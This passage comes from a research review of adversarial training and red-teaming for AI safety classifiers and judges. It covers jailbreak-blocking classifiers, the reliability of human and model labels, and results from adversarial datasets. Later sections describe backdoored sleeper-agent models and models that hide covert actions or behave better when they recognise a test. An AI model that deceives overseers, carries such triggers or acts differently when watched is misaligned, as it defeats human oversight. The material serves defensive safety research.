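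After the concession, the remaining claim is about how often an attacker succeeds. An attacker that fails too often to refute Redwood's argument can still save a lot of work. Suppose one in 50 of its candidates is a real failure, and a person can label a candidate in 15 seconds. Finding a failure then takes about 12 minutes of human time, roughly what Redwood's contractors needed with their tools against the first classifier. Random sampling would have needed about 30,000 labels to find one.

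The argument also omits a difference between writing and reading. Someone who writes a riddle starts from the answer, so they can write one they could not have solved. Similarly, a model told to hint at an injury has the intended meaning in its instructions, while the classifier sees only the finished text. This gives the writing model an advantage over the classifier even if both started with the same knowledge. The instructions don't guarantee the text's label, however, because the model may fail to follow them.

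Redwood tried to train an attacker. Since the team had no automatic way to recognise an injury, it trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which they gave very different answers. Unless such a snippet is ambiguous, at least one classifier must be wrong about it. But only missed injuries are useful, and the model gets the same reward when a classifier wrongly flags harmless text.

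Ziegler and colleagues report that the snippets were repetitive and often false alarms. The team kept no rigorous data on the attempt, so we don't know how often either problem occurred. False alarms were probably easier to find, as they had been in Beat the Machine before its designers split the task in two. Redwood could not separate the errors automatically because doing so required knowing which classifier was right.

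### Labels from a written list

Another approach is to choose the label first and then generate text to match it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to block *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. The aim was to keep people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks what users write, and another checks the model's replies as they appear.

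The work starts with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals. The developers then produce training data in several steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests, writes queries that cover the categories.
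2. The same kind of model writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals.
4. Software translates, paraphrases and otherwise varies the examples to widen their range.
5. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new ones, using the earlier queries as its material.

The developers also add harmless examples, some from outside contractors. Each generated text is labelled according to what the developers asked the model to write. People write the list of categories, so they judge whole categories rather than each of a huge number of texts. When a new danger appears, the developers can add a category and generate new data.

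The weak point of this method is that a generated text may not match its instructions. If the model refuses or goes off topic, the developers get a harmless text with a harmful label. Sharma and colleagues found it crucial to filter out such cases. They also warn that poor generated attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful reply from an unguarded model. They advise against using "harmless" queries that come close to the forbidden categories, because their labels are unreliable. Leaving these queries out probably makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes some of the examples where careful human judgement would be most valuable.

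The first version of the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for real use. For a later version covering chemical weapons, the developers greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and varied the examples in more ways. This version blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, and raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. Models graded the jailbreak results. In an earlier test with human attackers, many of the most successful entries seem to have exploited the automatic grading more than the classifiers, so relying on model labels caused problems in the evaluation too.

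*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which uses the same method of generating data. Human testers had found attacks on the earlier system in which a reply looked harmless unless read with the prompt. The main remedy was a classifier that reads the two together. The developers needed no special training data for this, because the existing input classifiers already did it well. More labelled replies would probably not have helped much, since a person who saw only the reply might also have called it harmless.

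The successor adds a *probe*, a very small classifier that takes the protected model's internal activity as input instead of its text. The developers trained it on the scores of a larger classifier, itself trained on generated data, instead of the labels from the generating process. The probe performed about as well with the scores as with the labels. Using more than a quarter of the examples did not improve it, which suggests that by that point it had little left to learn from that kind of data.

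The probe and the separate text classifier were trained on the same kind of data, but their scores on human-written attacks were less similar than those of two text classifiers, and combining them caught more attacks. Redwood had rewarded disagreement between two classifiers of the same type, so pairing a probe with a text classifier might have given it a more useful signal.

People were involved mainly in testing. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used in training, and a model graded how harmful the replies were. The finished system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic, where its decisions did not affect users. Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious weakness. None of their attacks worked on all eight test questions, but experts outside their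 programme had already found an attack that did so on an intermediate version. The developers suggest that more automated red-teaming and training data closer to real traffic could improve the system.

Automated auditing agents apply a similar division of labour to whole conversations. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a person writes a short description of a situation to investigate. One model then converses with the target model, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the target tries to use. A second model reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of bad behaviour. People can then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and confirm the model's labels. This method suits behaviour that develops only over many turns, which a single written snippet would not reveal. But people are unlikely to see a dangerous transcript that the scoring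 model rates as harmless, just as they would not have seen an offensive answer that Perez and colleagues' classifier missed.

### Choosing which failures to train on

When models can produce far more failures than a project can use, the project has to choose among them. The most common kind may already be well represented, and adding thousands more examples of it could crowd out the rest. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) have software learn which kinds to use. They tested it on fact-checking and on natural language inference, the task from Adversarial NLI, but not on dangerous content.

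A large language model writes inputs meant to have a given label, using similar training examples as a guide. The system discards every input that the target model labels correctly. Three other models judge the rest, and the system keeps an input only if all three agree with its intended label. Because models assign and confirm every new label, the method adds no human ones.

The system next groups the surviving failures by similarity. One group might contain mistakes about negation, another mistakes about numbers. For each group, the system records features such as its size, how badly the target does on it and how different it is from groups used before. A small neural network uses these features to decide whether to include the group in the next round of training. After the target retrains on a mixture of old and new examples, the network receives a reward for better results on validation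 data, minus penalties for getting worse on the original task and for using more data. Over several rounds, the network should learn which kinds of failure are worth including.

This method raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, from 88.5% to 92.6% on one standard test and from 54.7% to 72.0% on another. Kazoom and colleagues report that the method consistently did better than earlier ways of adding adversarial examples.

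It would need changes before a project could use it to prevent rare disasters. The system divides its budget of *B* examples among the chosen groups in proportion to their size:

examples from group *k* = B × (failures in group *k*) / (failures in all chosen groups).

If 1,000 examples were divided in proportion to group size among chosen groups containing 10,000 failures, a group of three failures would get 0.3 of an example. The reward also favors common failures, because fixing one that occurs once in 100,000 texts barely changes the average result on validation data. To eliminate rare failures, a project could reserve some examples for small groups and have people decide which groups are serious enough to include.

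The unanimous vote also limits which failures the method can find. A failure is kept only if the target gets the example wrong and all three judges get it right, so the target is learning from models that already do better on those examples. This works well for a small target when stronger judges are available. If the target is as capable as the judges, they will probably share many of its mistakes, and the vote will discard the failures that developers most need to see.

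## Getting labels that can be trusted

Filtering failures by a vote among models may discard real ones. The judgment of the people who wrote the texts isn't enough either, since labellers found injuries in fewer than half of the snippets that Redwood's contractors wrote by hand. Other people therefore have to label each text. They also make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on how common real failures are among the texts.

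### Why rare failures need better labels

Let π be the share of texts that are real failures. Let *s* be the labeller's sensitivity, the share of real failures that they recognise, and *e* their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts that they wrongly call failures. The share of "failure" labels that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)e).

Suppose a labeller reads 100,000 random stories that a filter has accepted, and three of them describe an injury (π = 0.003%). If the labeller recognises every injury but wrongly flags one harmless story in 1,000, they will flag the three real failures and about 100 harmless stories, so only about 3% of their "failure" labels will be right.

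Now suppose the same person reads 1,000 adversarial texts, of which 600 are real failures. These texts are harder to judge, so the false-alarm rate rises to 5%. The labeller flags the 600 failures and 20 of the 400 harmless texts, so about 97% of the "failure" labels are right.

The odds that a "failure" label is right are

π/(1 − π) × s/e.

Switching to adversarial texts lowers *s/e* by a factor of 50 but raises π/(1 − π) by a factor of about 50,000. A "failure" label is therefore more likely to be correct on an adversarial text, even though the text is harder to judge.

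"Safe" labels are less reliable in the adversarial set. If the labeller misses one failure in ten, nearly all their "safe" labels on the random stories are still right, but in the adversarial set, 60 of the 440 texts they labelled safe would be real failures. These errors may do the most harm, because training on them teaches the classifier to keep accepting failures it already accepts.

Labelling errors on harmless text also limit how precise a filter can be. Swanda and colleagues, who build filters at Cisco, say that a labelling error rate above their target false-positive rate "would be unworkable". If reviewers label one in 200 harmless prompts as an attack, developers cannot use the reviewers' labels to check that a filter flags only one in 1,000 harmless prompts.

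### How often people disagree

The people who labelled Redwood's test data disagreed on 0.39% of random snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones. If two labellers make independent mistakes at the same low rate, they disagree about twice as often as each one is wrong. On that assumption, each labeller was wrong on about 0.2% of random snippets and 5% of adversarial ones, not far from the illustrative rates above. These estimates are rough, because two labellers can make the same mistake and so not disagree.

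The adversarial figure of 10.2% is also uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues report 351 disagreements, which at that rate implies about 3,440 snippets, but their adversarial test set has only 1,584. If all 351 were in that set, the rate would be 22%.

Raw disagreement can look reassuringly low when failures are rare. The 0.39% comes to 391 snippets, in a set with only 2,447 injuries. Researchers often report a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

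κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where *pₒ* is how often two labellers agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for larger groups.

Two labellers like the one who read the 100,000 random stories would agree on 99.8% of them, but their kappa would be only 0.03, because they would both label nearly every story harmless and rarely flag the same one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, and reports raw agreement alongside it. When looking for rare failures, though, the low kappa is a useful warning, since about 97% of each labeller's "failure" labels are wrong.

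Researchers who work from written definitions and examples can agree closely on labels. In *Code Red!* (2025), three of the researchers used such guidance to separately label 1,000 answers that language models gave to programming requests, some of them harmful. Their pairwise kappas were between 0.91 and 0.95. Most of the remaining disagreements arose because labellers overlooked brief warnings in long answers or differed over how helpful a reply had to be to count as a harmless answer instead of a refusal.

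A second reader can catch a warning that the first overlooked, but when the labeling rule is unclear, a second reader only adds another opinion until someone improves the rule. Redwood's data contains both problems. In one adversarial snippet, John tells Sara that he will text her about the weather if he manages to wound a man, and the completion is a text from him predicting snow. The implied injury is easy to miss but clear once the reader notices it.

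In a random snippet that one classifier missed, a character has a cut that needs stitches, and the completion says someone may have to stay for a couple of nights. This would count as an injury if it makes the cut seem worse than the prompt suggested, and careful readers could disagree about whether it does.

Agreement also depends on which model's outputs people are judging. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an overall alpha of 0.799 for ratings of harm, with 0.818 for replies from GPT-4o and only 0.534 for those from Claude Sonnet 3.5. Part of the gap may arise because alpha can be low when one label dominates, if nearly all of Claude's replies received the same rating.

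### What the safeguards catch

A written rule with worked examples of difficult cases gives labellers a shared standard, and a qualifying test checks that they have understood it. Someone who mislabels one snippet in ten would still pass Redwood's ten-snippet test about 35% of the time, and someone who mislabels one in 20 would pass about 60% of the time. A test this short mostly catches people who have misunderstood the task, so staff also need to check later work.

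A second label helps more, but how much depends on how the project handles disagreements between the two labellers. The figures below assume that each labeller recognises 90% of failures and makes mistakes independently of the others. They use the same π and *e* as the earlier examples.

| Rule for calling a text a failure | Real failures recognised | "Failure" labels that are right, random texts | "Failure" labels that are right, adversarial texts |
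|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller says so | 90% | 3% | 96% |
| Two labellers both say so | 81% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Two labellers, and a third decides if they disagree | 97% | 91% | 99.5% |

For random texts, requiring two labellers to agree makes "failure" labels far more reliable but misses more real failures. A third labeller recovers most of those, and Redwood chose a more trusted person for this role. The actual gains are probably smaller than those in the table, since a misleading text that fools one reader may well fool another.

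Mistakes are more likely to be independent if labellers don't know what answer to expect, which is another reason to hide the source of each text, as Redwood did. In a check of an automated judge, *SARSteer* (2025) went further and hid which model had written each reply, what defence the model had, and how the judge had labelled the reply.

Labellers also need a way to say that they are unsure. Redwood mistakenly left this option out when collecting its test labels, so many borderline adversarial snippets have the same "Yes" label as plain descriptions of injury. Forcing a choice may also have raised the disagreement rate, because two people with the same doubt can choose different labels.

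A graded scale preserves more of this information. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of model safety in South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's labels with people's on a 5% sample. Giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.71 for misinformation and from 0.56 to 0.61 for ambiguous prompts, so some of the apparent disagreement was about degree.

### Why rewarding low scores produces borderline texts

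Redwood's contractors rewrote snippets on a page with the instruction that their own label should "still clearly be a Yes", but the page measured only the classifier's score, not how clear the injury was. Plain descriptions of injury tend to score high, so contractors could easily lower the score by removing evidence of the injury until there was barely enough left for a Yes.

If a project pays writers for low classifier scores and accepts any text that labellers confirm is injurious, writers earn the most by making the injury just clear enough for labellers to confirm. Labellers are most likely to disagree about these borderline texts and make most of their mistakes on them, so some submissions will pass only because the labellers were wrong. Once a score is below the threshold, the project could pay more for injuries that labellers find clearer and more severe, rather than for even lower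 scores.

The remedy Ziegler described to Filan was to define catastrophe narrowly and use a wider definition for training. This would also make labelling errors less harmful. For the story filter, the narrow definition might cover only serious injuries that the completion plainly describes. The wider definition would also cover hints, old injuries and anything the labellers were unsure about.

Most doubtful cases would then fall near the edge of the wider definition, where a wrong label does less damage. The filter may reject some text unnecessarily if labellers wrongly include a harmless remark, or accept something that was never a catastrophe if they leave out a faint hint of an old wound. Ziegler thinks a narrow definition is realistic because the catastrophes he worries about are a small part of what a system could do.

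The extra margin means rejecting some harmless output, which matters more in tasks with less freedom than storytelling. A narrow definition also makes failures rarer, which by itself makes "failure" labels on random text less reliable. Only one of the four injuries that Redwood's classifiers missed in random text was clear. If a narrow definition cut π to a quarter of its value, the labels would become more reliable only if the false-alarm rate fell by a larger factor. Such a fall seems likely if most false alarms come from borderline texts, but Redwood did not test this.

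### How well models judge compared with people

A model that labels outputs, often called a *judge*, can agree well with people on suitable material. *SARSteer* tested a judge on 500 replies from models that accept spoken input. The judge agreed with people on 90.8% of the replies (kappa 0.811). It missed three of the 186 replies that people considered unsafe and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, often because of their topic.

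With those error rates, the judge would be useful on an adversarial set in which 60% of the texts were real failures, because about 92% of its "failure" labels would be right. On the random stories, where three in 100,000 are failures, only about one in 4,600 of its "failure" labels would be right.

Some automated judges miss many harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 replies to harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the replies that people called harmful, and 83.5% of its "harmful" labels were right. Three general chat models found only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies, though 81% to 94% of their "harmful" labels were right. When the researchers added harmless-looking framing around unchanged harmful text, every chat model changed its verdict in at least 57% of cases.

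Text from attacks is harder to judge even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels on replies that several kinds of attack drew from four open models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. Attacks can produce garbled text unlike the judges' training data, and judges that work on one model's replies may do worse on another's. Some attacks also generate many replies and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful, which favours replies that the judge has wrongly flagged. In much the same way, writers who push for low scores favour text that human labellers get wrong.

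That result probably understates how well the judges would do on a full set of replies, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. The labels are also imperfect. Outside labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz, and a review of 90 of their assignments found 95% agreement.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are probably right, because the paper says there were fewer replies at each higher level of harm. If so, only about 22% of the replies that the first judge flagged were harmful.

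People are still needed even when several automated judges are used. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports pairwise kappas of only 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66 among three automated judges. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer replies about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. An average score can hide a category in which a judge misses most failures. In *IndicSafe*, agreement between GPT-4o and people also varied by category, from a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

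### When a model may replace the second labeller

A model can reasonably replace the second labeller if a person gives the first label and another person settles every disagreement. The model's mistakes then enter the data only if the first person makes the same mistakes. If that person misses 10% of failures and the model independently misses 2%, both will miss only 0.2%. With a chat model that finds 6% of harmful replies, 94% of the first person's correct "failure" labels would go to the person settling disagreements, and the model would catch hardly any of the failures the first person missed.

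Before relying on a model's labels, a project should compare them with people's labels on texts from its own current round of attacks, separately for each kind of failure. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends reporting how a judge performs on a sample labelled by people and testing whether simple changes can fool it. By the rule of three, a judge must recognise every one of about 300 confirmed failures before a project can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. With the three misses in 186 from *SARSteer*, the true miss rate could still be above 4%.

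Good results in one round may not last, because new attacks produce new kinds of text. Swanda and colleagues continue to have people review some of their automated labels, to detect when the labels start to diverge from human judgement. The judge should also be as different as possible from the classifier under attack. If the two share a blind spot, the judge will tend to label text safe when the classifier has missed an injury in it, and the third reader will see that text only if the first reader noticed the injury.

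## Training on the labelled failures and repeating the cycle

Once labellers have confirmed a failure, the developers add it to the training data, where it may be one text among hundreds of thousands. It can still have a large effect, because training pushes hardest on the examples that the classifier gets most wrong. With the usual method of training, the strength of the push that one example gives to the classifier's output is

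|s − y|,

where *s* is the current score, and *y* is 1 if the label says the text is injurious and 0 if it says harmless. An injury that the classifier scored at 0.002 pushes its score up with a strength of 0.998. A harmless text with the same score pushes down with a strength of 0.002, so the one failure counts for about 500 such texts. Wrong labels are costly for the same reason. If labellers mistakenly call a harmless text injurious, it pushes as hard as a real failure.

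Developers can strengthen a failure's effect on the classifier by including it in the training data several times. But the copies add no new information, and the classifier may memorise the text instead of learning what it has in common with other injurious texts. Adding or repeating failures also makes injuries look more common than they are, which tends to raise the scores of harmless texts too. If all scores rise together, raising the threshold cancels the change and the filter is no better than before. Training has helped only if the injurious texts that the classifier used to miss now score higher than more of the harmless texts.

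Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect offensive chat messages. They gave the new examples the weight that worked best on held-out data, then used held-out data again to adjust the classifier's threshold for calling a message offensive.

### How much ordinary data to keep

Adversarial examples were a minority of the training data in the projects described so far. They made up 11% of the training set for Redwood's final classifier. The dialogue project combined 2,400 offensive messages with 21,600 safe ones and about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, so the offensive messages were less than 2% of the examples before weighting.

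Models trained only on adversarial data do considerably worse on standard tests than models also trained on ordinary data. Nie and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on only the 163,000 examples in Adversarial NLI, and it scored 83.5% on a standard test of the same task. It scored 92.6% when the training data also included ordinary examples.

They also tried replacing 163,000 of the 943,000 ordinary examples with the same number of adversarial ones. Accuracy on held-out failures rose from 48% to 73% for the first round of attacks, from 25% to 42% for the second and from 31% to 41% for the third. Accuracy on ordinary tests did not fall, evidently because the model had already learned most of what it could from ordinary examples.

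### Results by round

Training on one round of failures does not necessarily protect a model against the next round. The clearest figures in Adversarial NLI are for BERT, an older model. Writers attacked it only in the first round, so the later failures were not selected for fooling it. Guessing would score 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures | Ordinary test |
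|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| Round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
| All three added | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

BERT scores zero on the first test by design, because the test contains only examples that BERT got wrong. On the third round's failures, BERT did no better than guessing until it trained on examples from that round. Some of this gap comes from the new kinds of text in round three. But round two used Wikipedia passages like those in round one, and training on the first round's data still raised BERT's score on round two by less than four points.

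The dialogue project compared adversarial messages with the same number of offensive messages that people wrote without a classifier to beat. It measured results with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where *P* is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive (precision) and *R* is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags (recall).

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Messages written freely | Adversarial messages, all rounds |
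|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Trained on 3,000 freely written messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Trained on 3,000 adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The 3,000 messages in each set include those held out for testing. Adversarial training helped most against adversarial messages, but it lowered the classifier's score on the Wikipedia comments by about five points. Recall on those comments rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%, so the classifier caught more offensive comments and wrongly flagged many more harmless ones. Some of that change may only reflect the classifier's cut-off, which Dinan and colleagues tuned on the newly collected messages. A similar drop in precision would lead the story company to reject more harmless stories.

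### Twenty rounds against ordinary data

Three rounds may be too few to judge the method. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20, using the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. To make this affordable they used only ten passages, from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and the physics of sound. Writers worked under one of three conditions:

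- they saw no model;
- they tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout;
- they tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Each group wrote 11,000 statements, 550 per round, and a round took about a day. Other workers labelled every statement without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers discarded statements without strong agreement. The writers who faced the retrained model ended up with fewer examples (6,911) than those who saw no model (7,684), so quantity does not explain the results.

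For the main test, experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same passages without trying to fool any model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, so stopping then, after 2,000 statements, would have made adversarial collection look like a waste of effort. By round 20 the order had reversed, and the model trained on data from the retrained-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%.

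The best evidence on how often to retrain comes from comparing the retrained model with one that was never retrained. Writers fooled the unchanged model at about the same rate throughout, but they fooled the retrained model less and less often, and their sentences became more complex as they looked for new ways to do it. When the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on each collection, it scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the unchanged model and 85.8% with data from the retrained one. Having writers try to fool a model therefore added 1.5 points, and retraining that model added another 1.2. Each update used all the examples collected so far, which should make the model less likely to lose earlier improvements.

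Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on two existing datasets unrelated to the ten passages. Models trained on each of the three kinds of data performed about the same as the starting model, so 20 rounds had produced no measurable improvement outside the passages the writers had worked on.

### A randomised comparison in question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found that adversarial data could make results elsewhere worse. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either normally or with a bonus for each question that fooled a model. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions about the same 10,000 passages. For each model that writers attacked, the researchers then built three training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions per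 passage:

- questions that had fooled the model;
- a random selection from the writers who were trying to fool it, successful or not;
- questions from the writers who saw no model.

Training on adversarial questions usually improved performance on adversarial tests from an earlier project. RoBERTa answered 21.9% of questions exactly right on the hardest of these tests after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

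On 12 outside datasets, however, models trained on ordinary questions mostly did better. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12, by more than ten percentage points on six. On a set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. Adding the new questions to the researchers' original 23,100 narrowed the gap on some datasets, but ordinary questions were still often the better addition.

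The random selection usually did better than the questions that had fooled the model. This seems to conflict with Adversarial NLI, where confirmed failures were much more useful for training than examples nobody had checked. Bad labels may explain the difference. Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about 20% of their questions, so some of the apparent failures were probably faulty questions or wrong answers. In Adversarial NLI, only about half of the apparent failures were confirmed when other people checked them. If the question-answering data was similar, the questions that fooled the model had a higher share of bad labels than the random selection.

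### Why the studies disagree less than they seem to

All four projects found that training on adversarial data helps on adversarial tests. On other tests, the gains seem to depend on whether the writers happened to target the weakness being tested. Adversarial NLI's writers relied heavily on numbers in the first two rounds. After training on their examples, RoBERTa's score on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, while its score on a test of negation barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.2%.

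Kaushik and colleagues saw something similar. Their results on outside datasets were poor, with the main exception of DROP, which demands a lot of numerical reasoning. The writers attacking BERT had asked more numerical questions than the ordinary writers. DROP is also adversarial, so this example fits either explanation. The expert test in the 20-round study shared its passages with the training data, which would explain why the gains appeared there and not elsewhere.

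None of these studies measured very rare failures. Their models were wrong on at least several per cent of the test examples, whereas Redwood's baseline missed two injuries in 100,000 random snippets. A change of a few points in average accuracy on an outside dataset is weak evidence of whether training has removed a failure that occurs once in 50,000 stories. The studies are more useful as a warning about gaps in coverage. If nobody on the red team thinks of hospital discharge letters, training on thousands of rewritten fight scenes probably won't reduce failures on such letters.

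### Learning to recognise the attack

A model can also do better on adversarial tests by learning what an attack looks like. Redwood's team suspected that its classifier had done this with the oddly worded rewrites.

A classifier that learned only to be suspicious of odd phrasing would have been right more often on Redwood's training data, because the rewrites made with the tools were injurious far more often (62% or 79%, depending on the account) than the ordinary snippets (10%). To remove this clue completely, injuries would have to be as common among the odd snippets as among the normal ones. Even if the 62% figure is right, Redwood had about 3,000 injurious rewrites and would have needed roughly 25,000 more harmless ones that looked just as odd.

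The offensive-message data has a more extreme version of the problem. Every adversarial message in it is offensive, and all the safe messages that Dinan and colleagues added came from friendly conversations between strangers. A classifier could separate the two partly by learning how crowdworkers write when they are trying to beat a filter. The extra false alarms on Wikipedia comments are consistent with this, though the choice of cut-off could also have caused them. The hate-speech writers who reversed labels with small edits avoided much of this problem because they produced hateful and harmless texts in the same style.

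The 20-round study is evidence that adversarial training does more than teach a model to recognise attacks. Adversarial training gave the best results even though the experts who wrote the test weren't trying to fool a model, so the test had no adversarial style to recognise.

The concern is more serious for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published an experiment on "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the misbehaviour persisted through standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

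This could happen if a model misbehaves on a certain phrase and, less reliably, on similar ones. Red-teamers who don't know the phrase will find some of the similar phrases, label the responses as failures and train the model on them. The model can fit all those labels by misbehaving only on the exact phrase. The red team then finds no more failures and concludes that the training worked. Because the researchers planted the triggers, the experiment does not show how often models would develop such behaviour on their own.

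OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a related effect in 2025 when they trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding what they had done from users. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found that recognising a test made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

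One response is to reject training that makes a model more likely to recognise evaluations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic had one AI model create data to correct another. They threw out any solution that had this side effect or made the second model more likely to refuse harmless requests. This should catch a model that shows measurable signs of recognising a test, but not one that recognises it without giving any sign.

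### When nobody can write the failing input

The cycle also stops working if the red team knows or suspects that a failure exists but cannot produce an input that triggers it, because people then have no text to label. This happens with the model that misbehaves when a scrambled version of its input begins with 80 zeros.

Hubinger's proposal for relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe a set of inputs instead of producing one. Here the description would be "texts whose hash begins with 80 zero bits". An overseer then examines the model and estimates how it would behave on such inputs. The training penalty is roughly

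P(input fits the description) × P(unacceptable behaviour, if it does).

No one has to find the input, but estimating the second probability without running the model on it requires a much better understanding of the model's internal workings than labelling does. A low first probability can also make the penalty negligible, as it would here unless the overseer accounted for the chance that someone would produce such a text on purpose.

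Latent adversarial training is easier to carry out. It attacks the numbers inside the model as it processes an ordinary input. Let *h(x)* be those numbers partway through the model, and *g* the rest of the computation. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the error as large as possible:

max L(g(h(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where *L* measures how wrong the output is, *y* is the label for *x*, and ε limits the size of the change. The developers then train the model to give the right output despite the change, and repeat. For the story filter, *x* could be a plain stabbing. The attacker would alter the classifier's internal numbers until it accepted the text, and training would teach it to reject the text anyway.

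This needs no new human labels, because the text doesn't change and so its label still applies. It might also activate the hidden rule. If some pattern of internal activity represents the presence of the 80 zeros, the attacker can switch that pattern on directly without finding a text that contains them. In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that adding such attacks to safety training removed planted backdoors more effectively than the same training without them, even though the researchers did not use the triggers.

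Like the image attacks described earlier, the method assumes that a small enough change leaves the correct label intact. This is harder to check here because people cannot read the model's internal activity to confirm that it still represents a stabbing. If ε is too large, the attacker can make the activity for a stabbing identical to that for a harmless scene, and no amount of training will let the rest of the model tell them apart. With too small an ε, the attack may never trigger the hidden behaviour. The altered activity may also be something that no real input would produce, in which case training against it lowers the model's performance to prevent a failure that could not happen.

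### How few examples can repair a known failure

When developers do have examples of a failure, they may not need many. In the study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model. These agents tried to correct ten known failures in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy) and complying with jailbreaks. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

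The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests that the agents had not optimised for. Most training data consisted of generated cases, which were generally labelled by simple rules rather than by people one by one. Of 1,601 methods, 74% used the target model's own outputs. For sycophancy, for example, nearly every method trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. Larger training sets did not produce better scores. Improvements did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark.

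The researchers then had a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and its best solution used around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. Published training pipelines for open models have used hundreds of thousands of examples or more. The model trained on Sonnet 5's best solution scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

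That comparison probably makes Sonnet 5's result look better than it was. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The audit also covered only the ten chosen failures, while full alignment training has to deal with many others.

Redwood used 18,910 adversarial examples and could still easily find inputs that its classifier got wrong, probably because the training had to teach a missing ability. The small classifier often failed to detect that a sentence described an injury, and it had to learn this from the examples. A large model that agrees with a mistaken user can often produce the right answer already, so a few thousand examples may be enough to make it do so. Fixing failures may therefore take fewer labels as models become more capable, at least for failures that don't come from a lack of ability.

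Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has nothing to optimise for when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They suggest building software that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that reliably provokes it. People or models would still have to find those first examples.

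## Measuring how reliable the system has become

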